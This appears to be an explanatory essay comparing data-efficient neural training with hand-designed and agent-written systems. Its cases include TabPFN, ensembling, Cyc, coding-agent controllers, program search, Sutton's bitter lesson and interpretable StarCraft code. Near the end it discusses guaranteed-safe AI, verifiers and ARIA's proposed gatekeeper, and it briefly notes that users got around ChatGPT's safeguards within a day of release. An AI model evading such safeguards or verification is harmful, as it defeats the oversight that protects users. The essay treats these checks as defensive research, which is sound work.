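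AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules, is the best-known case of developers removing such structure. AlphaFold 2 had equivariance to rotation built into the part that places atoms in space. Brehmer and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit from equivariance and used altered copies of the training data instead. This was probably because making altered copies takes almost no resources and an ordinary network is simpler to build and run. A false assumption can't be the reason, since a protein's shape doesn't depend on which way it faces.

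Even an exact symmetry can become a false assumption if the designer leaves something out. Brehmer and colleagues had to give their network the direction of gravity. Without it, an equivariant network would treat all directions alike and could not predict which way a single thrown ball will curve. More data would not fix this, so the error would have a floor like the one in the illustration.

### Priors made of invented data

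Few domains have a symmetry as simple as rotation. When designers can describe typical problems but can't build that description into a network's architecture, they can write a program that generates millions of examples to train the network on. McCoy and Griffiths did this with formal languages. The idea has worked best on tables, such as a spreadsheet of patients with their test results and diagnoses.

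TabPFN is a transformer trained only on synthetic tables. To make each table, a generator draws a random network of causes and effects, with random formulas and noise, and uses it to fill in rows. It then hides the answers in some rows, and TabPFN learns to predict them from the other rows. The version that Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2025 was trained on about 130 million such tables. Given a real table and rows to predict, it produces predictions at once without changing its weights. In effect, it averages over the many causal processes that could have produced the table, counting the likelier ones more.

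On tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning. Its successor, TabPFN-2.5, handles up to 50,000 rows. At its release in November 2025, its developers reported that it led TabArena, a standard benchmark for such methods. As with any prior, the saving depends on real tables resembling the invented ones used in training.

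Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tried to do without a specialised generator. They used two small transformers, both starting from random weights. One writes programs in a minimal language that can express any computation, and the other learns to predict the programs' output. The system resembles Solomonoff's predictor, except that the first network learns which programs are worth running.

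The main difficulty is deciding which programs to reward. Cowsik and colleagues reward a program if training on its output would change the learner's weights in a direction that matches the learner's recent learning. Rewarding output for being hard to predict would favour random noise, from which the learner can learn nothing. Using the weight-based reward, the generator found programs for Fibonacci numbers by round 512, whereas drawing programs at random would take more than 53,000 rounds on average to find one.

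The learner's predictions of real text, images, speech and music improved steadily with more computation, although it never trained on any of them. The researchers did use real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. A learner that practised on randomly drawn programs improved much more slowly. However, practice on a hand-designed grammar gave better predictions than self-play on text and computer code, the domain the grammar was made for, and much worse predictions on images, music and speech.

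Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) repeats a statement from Tel Aviv University that the method could help future systems learn more efficiently from real data. The main experiments do not test this, because they measure prediction without any training on real data. The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters and trained on up to 34 billion generated tokens. Cowsik and colleagues point out that self-play can teach general patterns, such as copying and nesting, but no facts about the world.

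Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, tested whether this kind of practice reduces the amount of real text a language model needs. They trained models first on artificial sequences and then on ordinary English. Some sequences consisted of brackets that must all close, and some came from grids of symbols that change step by step under a random rule. When this practice was added to the normal training, it helped models that then saw 50 or 100 million tokens of English, but the benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens.

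One interpretation is that the practice works like a fixed number of additional examples. If it were worth 20 million tokens of English (an invented figure), it would add 40 per cent to a supply of 50 million tokens but only 2 per cent to a supply of a billion. Such a head start matters less as data accumulate, unlike a lower *A*. Stern and colleagues also found that the models lost what they had learned from the artificial sequences once training switched to English. Mixing the sequences in throughout training prevented this forgetting but did not significantly improve the models' English.

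Practice on artificial sequences did even worse when compared with using the same computation for more training on English. With only 100 million tokens of English available, training on them again lowered prediction error more than training on any of the artificial sequences. Part of the benefit in earlier studies may also have come from a weak comparison. Stern and colleagues reproduced a published 5.4 per cent improvement in perplexity, then changed the size of the random starting weights. The models with and without practice both improved, but the one without practice improved more, and the gap closed. They mention that another team reported better benchmark scores from such practice in larger models but did not claim better text prediction.

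The difference between tables and English probably lies in how much there is to learn besides general patterns. A table of 200 patients may follow a fairly simple rule, and a good prior supplies most of what a learner needs to find it. English contains a huge number of words, idioms and facts that a bracket generator could not produce.

### How frugal can a plain network become?

The BabyLM competition has teams train language models on about as many words as a child encounters, so its results suggest how much better training methods can achieve without more data. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* describes the first round, in 2023. The winning entries used an improved transformer design called LTG-BERT. On the contest's tests, many of which concern grammar, they outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried giving their models easy material before harder material,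 as people do with children, but this mostly didn't help.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could become with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. Training a larger network on the same text many times helps at first, but then the network starts memorising the text and its predictions on new text get worse.

The first of their two changes was stronger *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so that a weight stays large only if the data keep supporting it. The best setting for their largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. Weight decay is a soft prior of the kind Wilson recommends, and it requires no knowledge of language.

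The second change was *ensembling*, which means training several networks from different random starting weights and combining their predictions. Suppose one network gives the right word a probability of 0.5 in one sentence and 0.1 in another, and a second network does the reverse. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so each network has an average loss of 1.50. If we average their probabilities, the right word gets 0.3 both times, and the loss drops to 1.20. Kim and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the probabilities instead, but the benefit also depends on the networks making different mistakes.

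The table shows their results for 200 million tokens. The last two rows are estimates for unlimited computation.

| Training method | Loss on new text | Perplexity | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text and larger networks | 3.75 | 43 | None (baseline) |
| The same with strong weight decay | 3.43 | 31 | 2.29-fold |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 24 | 5.17-fold |

The best ensemble actually trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, but one small network trained on text generated by an ensemble of eight others of the same size kept 83 per cent of that ensemble's improvement.

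Kim and colleagues also repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a learning curve to each method. All three curves had nearly the same floor and a β of 0.23 or 0.24, so the improvements lowered only *A*, by about a third. Because the curves are so flat, that reduction is enough for a fivefold saving in data, and the fits predict that the saving will persist with more data. But each fit uses only four amounts of data, the largest of which is about 1/20,000 the size of DeepSeek-V4's pretraining corpus.

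They report a larger, 17.5-fold saving for further training of an existing language model on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on 73 billion. But the single model used the original training settings, and better settings might have raised its score, which would make the saving smaller. On the 4 billion tokens, changing only the number of examples per training step raised the average from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent.

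In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) took these methods further with even less text. They trained networks of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, or about 77 million words, which is within the range that a child hears by age twelve. They built the ensemble by saving a copy of a network after every two passes through the text, rather than training every member from the beginning. Between copies, they raised the learning rate to push the network towards a different solution and then lowered it again. They also trained each new copy to match the previous copy's predictions, and in the final system they gave more weight to copies that worked well together on text held back from training.

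After 960 passes in total, Mandal and colleagues' system predicted new text as well as the standard starting model for the task would with 12.9 times as much data. An ordinary ensemble of eight heavily regularised networks already reached about tenfold, so most of the saving did not come from the new techniques. The gain in ability was also small, with the average score on three simple multiple-choice tests rising from 64.4 per cent for the ordinary ensemble to 66.0 per cent for the new system.

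How to set up such training is still an open problem. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that, under earlier recipes, more computation could make a model worse. Their recipe, which adjusts settings such as weight decay to the size of the network, reduced perplexity on 100 million tokens by 14 per cent compared with those recipes.

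These methods help much less when data are plentiful. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that strong weight decay makes repeated text more useful but raises the loss at every computing budget when the model sees each text only once. Training time also limits these methods. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best result on a fixed corpus can require an impractically long series of training steps, and that more processors do not solve the problem because each step has to wait for the one before.

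### Companies betting on less data

Two startups founded by AI researchers have made data efficiency their main goal. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. The company is considering new training objectives and possibly a replacement for gradient descent. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, aims for models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. In early 2026 it was seeking to raise between $500 million and $1 billion.

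Investors are taking the idea seriously. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million at its launch and, according to Cadena 3's *Flapping Airplanes, la startup de IA, levanta $1.000 millones* (2026), another $1 billion on 21 October 2026. UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation* describes part of its technology, a software framework that keeps graphics processors busy by running training and other work together. The framework would make computation cheaper without changing how much a model learns from each example.

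Cheaper computation could still save data indirectly, because ensembles and repeated training use extra computation to reduce the data needed. But the 12.9-fold saving on 100 million tokens covers only about one of the five or six powers of ten in Flapping Airplanes' estimate, and Core Automation's hundredfold target would cover two.

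## What holds designed systems back, and what would make them competitive?

Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation hope to save data by changing how machines learn. An older approach was to write into the system what it would otherwise have to learn from data. This has worked on games, puzzles and household objects when designers knew what kind of problem to expect. In most other settings, designed systems have lost ground to deep learning, which has had cheap data and computation. Designed systems take a lot of labour to write, need symbols as input, and may use the wrong categories. The number of possibilities they must search also grows very quickly as problems get larger.

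### Writing the knowledge down

An *expert system* applies rules that programmers collect by interviewing specialists. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began building a far broader one, Cyc, to cover the everyday knowledge that people never bother to state. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995, *CYC*).

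Lenat thought machines could not learn such things by reading, because they would already need to know them in order to read. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. His team therefore planned to enter about a million statements by hand, then have Cyc start learning from text in the mid-1990s.

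By 1995 Cyc's developers had spent a person-century on roughly a million statements about 100,000 concepts. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. These figures imply about 10,000 statements per person-year in the first decade and 15,000 over the whole project, so having a large store of knowledge did not greatly reduce the work of adding more. Rule counts are only a rough guide, though. Lenat points out that a single statement that different professions rarely overlap replaces about a million statements about particular pairs.

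Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing after finding in an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. But Cyc's staff still had to interview experts and read documents for each customer.

Hand-written knowledge would be much more competitive if it took little work to write, and coding agents may make that possible. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, tested this on tables of data, with questions such as whether a customer will leave a company. Their system, CLIPPER, gives a language model up to 100 labelled examples, favouring those that its existing rules get wrong, and prompts it to write one new rule in Python. CLIPPER then checks the rule on all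 the training examples and gives the rule a weight. If the rule covers "yes" examples with a total weight of 0.30 and "no" examples with a total weight of 0.10, the rule's weight is about ½ ln(0.30/0.10), or 0.55. To classify a new case, CLIPPER adds up the weights of the rules that apply and a default weight.

An older method, SLIPPER, runs the same loop but finds each rule by searching through simple conditions. The table shows the average error on seven datasets. In this version, the language model could also check how many training examples a draft rule covered.

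| Training examples | Language model writes the rules | Search finds the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 26.2% |
| 250 | 23.2% | 23.9% |
| 600 | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.4% | 22.0% |
| 2,000 | 22.2% | 21.3% |

The language model did better than the search with few examples but worse with many. When the researchers also told it which single conditions the search had found most useful, the model stayed ahead until 2,000 examples. Some of its advantage came from pretraining, since replacing the names of columns and categories with meaningless codes raised its error at 250 examples from 22.7 to 23.8 per cent on a slightly larger set of tables. The study compared CLIPPER only with rule learners, tree learners and similar readable methods, so it doesn't show how CLIPPER would compare with a network such as TabPFN.

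A CLIPPER run costs about $0.04 and usually produces between four and 14 rules, so each rule costs a cent or less. Cyc's rules cost about $7 each, but they cover a much wider range of topics, and nobody had a set of labelled examples to check them against. Coding agents have made it cheap to write rules, but not to check them unless labelled examples exist.

Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, found something similar in fluid dynamics. The controllers they tested adjust jets or heaters to steady a simulated flow or reduce drag. Coding agents wrote short, readable controllers using the same number of simulation steps as deep reinforcement learning, without access to the simulator's hidden variables. The best agent-written controller beat the best deep-learning one on eight of 13 problems, tied on two and lost on three. In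 one turbulent channel, the agent-written controller cut drag by almost 40 per cent and the deep-learning one by about 30 per cent.

The agents cost about $12 per problem, but the quality of their work varied widely. On seven of the problems, GPT-5.5's average score was more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's. Cheap design labour therefore depends on a strong language model, and any count of the data a designed system uses should include that model's pretraining data.

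### Turning raw input into symbols

A designed system can't apply a rule about keys and doors until something identifies the keys and doors. EMPA was given a list of objects, and PoE-World's designers had to patch an object detector for each game. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) proposes using a neural network to divide a scene into discrete parts that a program search can then work with. It presents this as a research direction and does not measure how well it works.

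A pretrained vision network could do the job, but its training images would then count towards the system's data. The network that matched Monty on household objects had trained on 14 million images. Even divided among 1,000 tasks, that would be 14,000 images per task.

Small errors in perception also add up. If a network identifies each object correctly 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will describe a scene of 20 objects entirely correctly only about 67 per cent of the time. A planner that treats the description as certain will therefore work from a wrong description about a third of the time.

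When the input is text, a language model can write the perception step as a program. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, write Python rules that extract values such as a creatinine reading from patients' notes. The rules scored 93.7 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed and wrong values. Patterns the researchers wrote with Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model, scored 95.3. Once written, the rules can process new notes without a neural network. Writing a short program that finds a mug in a photograph would be much harder.

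Giving a program more raw data can make it perform worse. Garnier and colleagues replaced one agent's readings from a limited set of sensors with quantities calculated from the whole simulated flow around a cylinder. Its best controller then scored −0.33, compared with −0.12 when it used the sensors. A deep-learning controller that used the sensors scored 0.00. They suggest that the extra information enlarged the search without making good controllers easier to find.

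Designed systems therefore have the best prospects where the input is already symbolic, as in databases, source code and readings from a few well-chosen instruments. With other kinds of input, they need a perception network that many tasks can share.

### Keeping the search manageable

If a language has 100 operations, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, programs of length ten. A computer that tested a million programs a second would need about three million years to try them all. If something narrowed each step to three candidates, only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, programs would remain, and the computer could test them in less than a tenth of a second.

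But the right operation has to be among the three candidates at each of the ten steps. If a network includes it 90 per cent of the time, the search keeps the right program only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the network includes it 99 per cent of the time, that rises to 90 per cent.

*An Introduction to Herb.jl* (2025) lists other common remedies, such as adding constraints and solving parts of the problem separately. If the search could check the first five steps on their own, it would need to try at most 100⁵ programs for each half, or 20 billion in all. ARC puzzles rarely allow this, because the demonstrations show the grid only before and after the whole transformation.

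Language models have been the most successful guides for program search so far. Knoop and Chollet report that Greenblatt's method of writing and testing programs scored 43 per cent on ARC Prize's public leaderboard with 2,048 programs per puzzle. Each tenfold increase in programs added roughly the same number of points, and they estimated that beating ARC-AGI-1 this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, about 50,000 times as many. Later models did far better without sampling on that scale, so improving the guide helped much more than lengthening the search.

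Learned guidance still has limits. *ReaComp* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as inefficient and unreliable on hard problems that need a large search, and proposes turning the models' reasoning into symbolic solvers. Cognizant's network-guided evolutionary search on ARC was also disappointing.

Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) avoid much of the enumeration. In their system, one network predicts a program and another executes it. Because the executor is also a network, gradient descent can adjust the program until it fits the examples. The system did better than test-time training on tasks that required new combinations of familiar parts. But gradient descent works only if a nearly correct program has a smaller error than a wrong one, which is not true for parity.

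A library of reusable functions, as in DreamCoder, shortens programs, but it can also make them harder to find. If a language of 100 operations gains 900 functions that don't shorten a ten-step program, the number of possible ten-step programs rises from 100¹⁰ to 1,000¹⁰, a ten-billion-fold increase. A system with a growing library therefore needs a way to search without considering most of the functions.

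DreamCoder's library worked in small domains. It is less clear how much a library helps on harder problems, because the DreamCoder-inspired system that did well on ARC-AGI-1 also used a language model to write its programs.

### Revising the categories

Even a perfect search fails if the designer represents the world badly. Cyc's team had this problem several times. They first stored knowledge in *frames*, which resemble forms with blanks to fill in. Frames were awkward for statements such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, so the team moved to a more expressive logical language.

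They also gave each statement a number for how certain it was. This became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, so the team switched to treating most statements as true by default. But defaults have exceptions. For example, you can usually see a person's nose but not their heart, except during heart surgery. So the team added contexts and recorded which ones each statement holds in. Each time, people noticed the fault and redesigned the system.

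Some systems can make part of such a revision themselves. AXIOM creates and merges types of object as it plays, but its designers decided that position, colour and shape would define them. DreamCoder adds new functions to its library, but it builds each one from the operations it started with, so the library makes some programs shorter without expanding what DreamCoder can express.

Coding agents have more freedom, because they can write any calculation. In one of Garnier and colleagues' problems, the task was to calm waves in a falling film of liquid. The agent wrote code that summarised the flow upstream of each jet by its average, slope, curvature and last value, a description it had not been told to use. The code then waited 11 time steps before acting, roughly the time the wave took to reach the jet.

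When the researchers doubled the number of jets from five to ten, the agent kept the same four features and changed only a few numbers, such as the delay, which fell to eight steps. On a harder version of the cylinder problem, the old controller scored −0.62 without changes and 0.24 after some further search. These repairs are useful, but the film experiment started with a good description, so it did not test whether the agent could recognise and replace a bad one.

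In its notes on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra invented a new notation for each game. Astra is a pretrained network, and designed systems have not yet matched its ability to choose categories.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building in knowledge comes from the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, bases it on four observations about the history of AI:

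1. AI researchers keep trying to put what they know about a problem into their systems.
2. Doing so always brings quick gains, and researchers find it rewarding.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even prevent further progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to exploit more computation.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a somewhat longer period, general methods gain far more from cheaper computation. Knoop and Chollet estimate that the price of computation has fallen a hundredfold every decade since 1940. At that rate, a training run that cost $400 million in 2023 would cost about $4 million in 2033.

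Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle. He argues that in practice, working on one takes time away from the other, and hand-written knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make general methods harder to use. He recommends building in methods of discovery rather than what people have already discovered.

The chess program Stockfish, for example, searches through possible moves and scores each position it reaches. Until August 2020, it calculated this score from chess concepts that experts had written and tuned by hand. Its developers then added a small neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that, in their tests, the network raised the program's Elo rating by about 90, enough to take 63 per cent of the points in games against the old version.

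The network beat the hand-written evaluation even though it typically halves the number of positions Stockfish can search per second. The hand-written evaluation was eventually about 250 Elo points weaker, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation. At that difference, the stronger side scores about 81 per cent of the points.

Stockfish's developers kept the old hand-written evaluation for five releases, partly because they thought it might supply useful inputs to the network or the search, but it never did. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) reproduces the note they wrote when they deleted it. The evaluation made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code, and removing it lowered the program's rating by roughly 2 Elo points.

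Stockfish still combines its neural network with a search program that people wrote, which examines more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. People have also put some chess knowledge back into Stockfish by choosing extra inputs for the network. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added inputs that show which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19 removed some of these and added inputs about pairs of pawns. Training determines how much each input matters.

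### How far the lesson reaches

Program synthesis relies on search, one of the two methods Sutton favours. His argument is strong against a hand-written list of chess concepts, but weaker against a powerful search over programs in a small language.

Program search needs learned guidance to benefit much from the falling price of computation that Sutton describes. Without guidance, if there are 100 operations to choose from at each step, each extra step multiplies the number of possible programs by 100. A hundredfold fall in price over a decade therefore lets the same budget search programs only one step longer. If a learned guide narrows each step to three candidates, the same fall allows about four more steps.

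Sutton also lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in. The evidence on this is mixed. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments on molecules, the networks with the most built-in geometry gained the largest advantage as data increased, while AlphaFold 3's developers removed such structure and lost nothing. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks build in convolution and certain invariances. Knowledge that is exactly true and easy to compute with seems to be an exception to his third observation.

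The most important reply to Sutton is that his examples come from chess, Go, speech and vision, where data were plentiful or became so. Stockfish's training set grew from millions of positions in 2020 to hundreds of billions in 2026 because computers can produce and score chess positions without human help. Data from robots, medical treatment and new laboratory experiments do not become a hundred times cheaper to collect each decade.

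Fluid dynamics gives some support to this reply, because every simulation step takes a lot of computing. Garnier and colleagues' agents found useful controllers in fewer steps than deep reinforcement learning did. On one heating problem, their controllers did about as well with 48 sensor readings as with 192, while a deep-learning controller got gradually worse with fewer readings. With only 12 readings, both did badly. All these experiments used simulators, so they are weaker evidence about physical robots or medicine.

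Designed systems can also work with scarce scientific data. Case and Danger extended AlexNot to search for differential equations, and it rediscovered known ones in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements. Finding an unknown equation would be harder, because the system's designers could not check in advance that their language had the operations needed to express it.

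Neural networks can compensate for scarce data with knowledge learned elsewhere or with extra computation, so scarce data do not automatically favour a designed system. TabPFN learned from synthetic tables, and ensembles use more computation to learn more from the same text. To compete, a designer has to supply better knowledge for the task than a pretrained network already has.

### Chollet's design

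François Chollet proposes combining neural networks with program search. Neural networks are good at fast, approximate judgements of similarity, while program search can find an exact rule from very few examples. Chollet compares this to chess, where a player calculates a few moves ahead but relies on intuition to choose which moves to calculate.

The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes how such a system would work. Deep learning would extract reusable functions from large datasets and store them in a shared library. For each new problem, a network would predict which functions would help, and a symbolic search would assemble them into a program. The system would then add any useful new functions to the library, so later problems would need less search.

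In the earlier ARC puzzle, the library might contain functions for finding objects, counting cells and erasing objects. The network would put these near the top of its list, and the search would only have to combine them into "keep the object with the most cells". DreamCoder already does this on a small scale. Chollet's version would need to work across many domains and would draw on far more data, so the data used to build its library and train its network would have to count as pretraining.

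Part of Chollet's original case for the design has not held up. In 2024 he argued that language models cannot handle even slight novelty, and that scaling them would not solve ARC. Claude Opus 5 has since scored over 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3. His argument about efficiency is stronger, because he judges intelligence by how much information a system needs to acquire a new skill, and these models needed enormous amounts of pretraining.

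Chollet is pursuing his design at Ndea, a lab he founded with Zapier co-founder Mike Knoop. McKay reports in *François Chollet Launches Ndea, a New AI Lab Focused on AGI* that the lab aims to merge program synthesis with deep learning. The start-up investor Y Combinator lists Ndea as founded in 2024, with a team of 15. In April 2026, Ndea said it was trying to build an alternative to deep learning called "Symbolic Descent". The announcement contains no measurements, so it is not evidence that the design works. A convincing test would compare Symbolic Descent with a neural network on new tasks and count all the data that went into Symbolic Descent's library and guide.

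### When a designed system should win

Whether a hand-designed system is worth paying for depends on the price of data. Suppose a neural network needs *m*ₙ examples to reach the required performance, a designed system needs *m*_d, and each example costs *c*. If the design work costs *D* more than setting up the network, the designed system is cheaper when *c* × (*m*ₙ − *m*_d) exceeds *D*.

For example, if $50,000 of engineering saves 1,000 robot trials, it pays for itself when a trial costs more than $50. If a coding agent does the same work for $12, the break-even cost falls to 1.2 cents per trial. Sharing a design across several tasks lowers it further.

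The table lists the conditions that favour a designed system and a way to measure each one.

| Condition | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Design costs less than the data it saves | Total cost of each system at equal performance, including failed designs and the checking of rules |
| Symbols are available or cheap to obtain | Drop in score when detected symbols replace perfect ones, and the data used to train the detector |
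| Search stays manageable | Number of programs tried as solutions get longer, and how often the guide keeps the right operation at every step |
| The categories fit, or the system can replace them | Whether error stops falling as data increase, and the score after a change the designer did not foresee |
| Data will remain scarce | Number of examples at which a network overtakes, compared with the number anyone can expect to collect |
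| The design works beyond the cases its designer studied | Score on new tasks after the design is frozen |

Kumar and colleagues ran something close to the last test when they chose CLIPPER's prompts and settings on ten datasets and reported its results on others. Researchers should test a pretrained network the same way, on tasks created after its training ended.

Stockfish's old evaluation met several of these conditions. A chess position is already symbolic, the search worked well, and the experts' concepts were good enough for the engine to beat any human player. It lost because chess positions became very easy to generate and score. Designed systems have better prospects in fields where each new example will still require a patient, a robot or an experiment.

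## Would a designed system be easier to understand, correct and verify?

Many supporters of designed systems care more about control than about saving data. They hope people could read such a system and predict what it will do, change one behaviour without disturbing the others, and prove limits on what it can do. A system can have one of these three properties without the others. For example, engineers can prove that some small neural networks keep a machine within safe limits, although nobody can understand the networks by reading their weights.

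### Reading a retreat rule

The StarCraft programs from Zhang and colleagues' experiments are a useful test case, because they are short and effective, and a coding agent wrote them. In one battle, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and five Zealots, which fight at close range, face three Stalkers and six Zealots. In simplified form, each friendly Stalker follows this rule:

```
if enemy_zealot_distance < 2.8:
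    retreat()
elif steps_since_last_shot < 4 and enemy_zealot_distance < 5.7:
    retreat()
else:
    attack_if_in_range()
```

A reader can use this to predict, for example, that when an enemy Zealot is 4 map units away, a Stalker that fired two steps ago will back off, while one that fired five steps ago will shoot again.

The full code also determines the direction of the retreat. Each visible enemy pushes the Stalker away, and the push halves when the distance doubles. With one enemy 2 units to the east and another 4 units to the north, the pushes are 0.5 to the west and 0.25 to the south, so the Stalker should go west. But during the first 25 steps, the code adds 0.35 to the southward push, bringing it to 0.60, so the Stalker should go south instead.

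The code contains no explanation of the 0.35, the 2.8 or the 5.7. The agent may have calculated 2.8 from the units' speeds, or tried several numbers and kept the best. To find out whether 2.8 matters, a reader would have to rerun the battle with other values. A reader could also easily miss that the retreat rule applies only if the unit's observation consists of exactly 136 numbers, which is how the program identifies this map.

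Some of the agent's programs contain hardly any rules. Given ten recordings of a simulated running robot, the agent wrote a program that predicts each movement by *kernel ridge regression*, a statistical method that gives more weight to recorded examples from similar situations. The formula is easy to look up, but the program's predictions depend on 10,000 recorded steps, and no line of code describes how the robot runs.

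Zhang and colleagues call their programs interpretable after examining selected examples themselves. This is fair evidence that specialists can follow short programs, but it doesn't measure how well people understand them. To test that directly, researchers could show people the code, describe a new situation and ask them to predict what the unit will do. A second group could make the same predictions about a neural network after watching it play.

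### Changing one behaviour

A change confined to one part of the code can still affect the whole team. Raising 2.8 to 3.5 would change when the Stalkers retreat without altering the Zealots' code, but the Stalkers would shoot less often and the Zealots would have to do more of the fighting.

Zhang and colleagues tested their programs with the units' sight range set longer or shorter than the normal 9 map units. They ran each program unchanged, then let the agent revise it once without playing. The table shows the share of battles won.

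| Battle | Sight range | Original program | After one revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Stalkers against five Zealots | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Three Stalkers against five Zealots | 5 | 93% | 96% |
| Eight Marines against nine | 15 | 98% | 71% |
| Eight Marines against nine | 5 | 4% | 2% |
| Mixed force, eight against nine | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed force, eight against nine | 5 | 6% | 34% |

The revision helped the mixed force when it could see only a short distance, but it made the Marines perform worse when they could see further. So even the program's author could not reliably predict the effect of an edit.

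A reader can at least look for the fault in the code. It multiplies every distance by 9, the normal sight range, which suggests that the game reports distances as fractions of the sight range. If so, when the sight range is 5, the game reports an enemy 2 units away as 0.4. The program converts this to 3.6 units, and a Stalker that has not fired recently stays where it is. Someone could correct the 9 and rerun the battle to see how much of the drop this mistake explains. Finding a similar mistake in a network's weights would be much harder.

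Designers can also make part of a neural system easy to edit. *Updates* (Artzi, 2026) describes *limited memory language models*, which keep facts in an external knowledge base instead of in their weights. A developer could make such a model forget a person's address by deleting one entry. Artzi reports that the design naturally supported factual accuracy, unlearning and tracing answers to their sources. But the first version was brittle and had serious scaling problems, and Artzi's group is working on a new one.

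### Proving a limit

Suppose we want to prove that an enemy Zealot never gets within 1 map unit of a Stalker. We can't prove this from the program alone, because it also depends on how the enemy moves. So we assume, for illustration, that there is one enemy, which moves at most 1.5 units per step, and that the Stalker retreats at 2 units per step over open ground.

If the enemy is at least 2.8 units away, the Stalker may stand and shoot, and the gap shrinks to no less than 1.3. If the enemy is between 1.3 and 2.8 units away, the Stalker retreats and the gap grows by at least 0.5. A gap that starts at 1.3 or more therefore never falls below 1.3. Test battles could not prove this, however many were run. The proof also gives a possible reason for the 2.8 threshold, since any threshold above 2.5 would be safe under these assumptions. The proof does not hold if the Stalker backs into a wall or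 a second Zealot comes from behind.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose making arguments of this kind about advanced AI. They need three components:

- a world model (here, the speeds and the open ground)
- a *safety specification*, which defines acceptable outcomes (the gap stays above 1 unit)
- a *verifier*, which checks that the AI meets the specification in the world model and produces evidence that others can check

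The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide either. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

In this scheme, nobody needs to understand a neural network if the verifier can show that its outputs meet the specification. People do need to trust the world model and the specification, so these parts benefit most from explicit design. Engineers can write a world model by hand for an aircraft controller, but probably not for an economy. For harder cases, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a program, much as WorldCoder does, and having experts audit it. Specifications can also be hard to write formally, as with "never give harmful advice", though avoiding collisions is fairly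 easy to define.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent should build a symbolic summary of its world model while learning the model. A verifier could then use the summary to detect departures from the specification as the agent acts. The paper cites earlier work measuring the error such a summary introduces. This error matters because a proof about an inaccurate summary would be of little use.

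### Safeguarded AI narrows its aim

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to put these ideas into practice. ARIA aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work, such as balancing an energy grid, with mathematical safety guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

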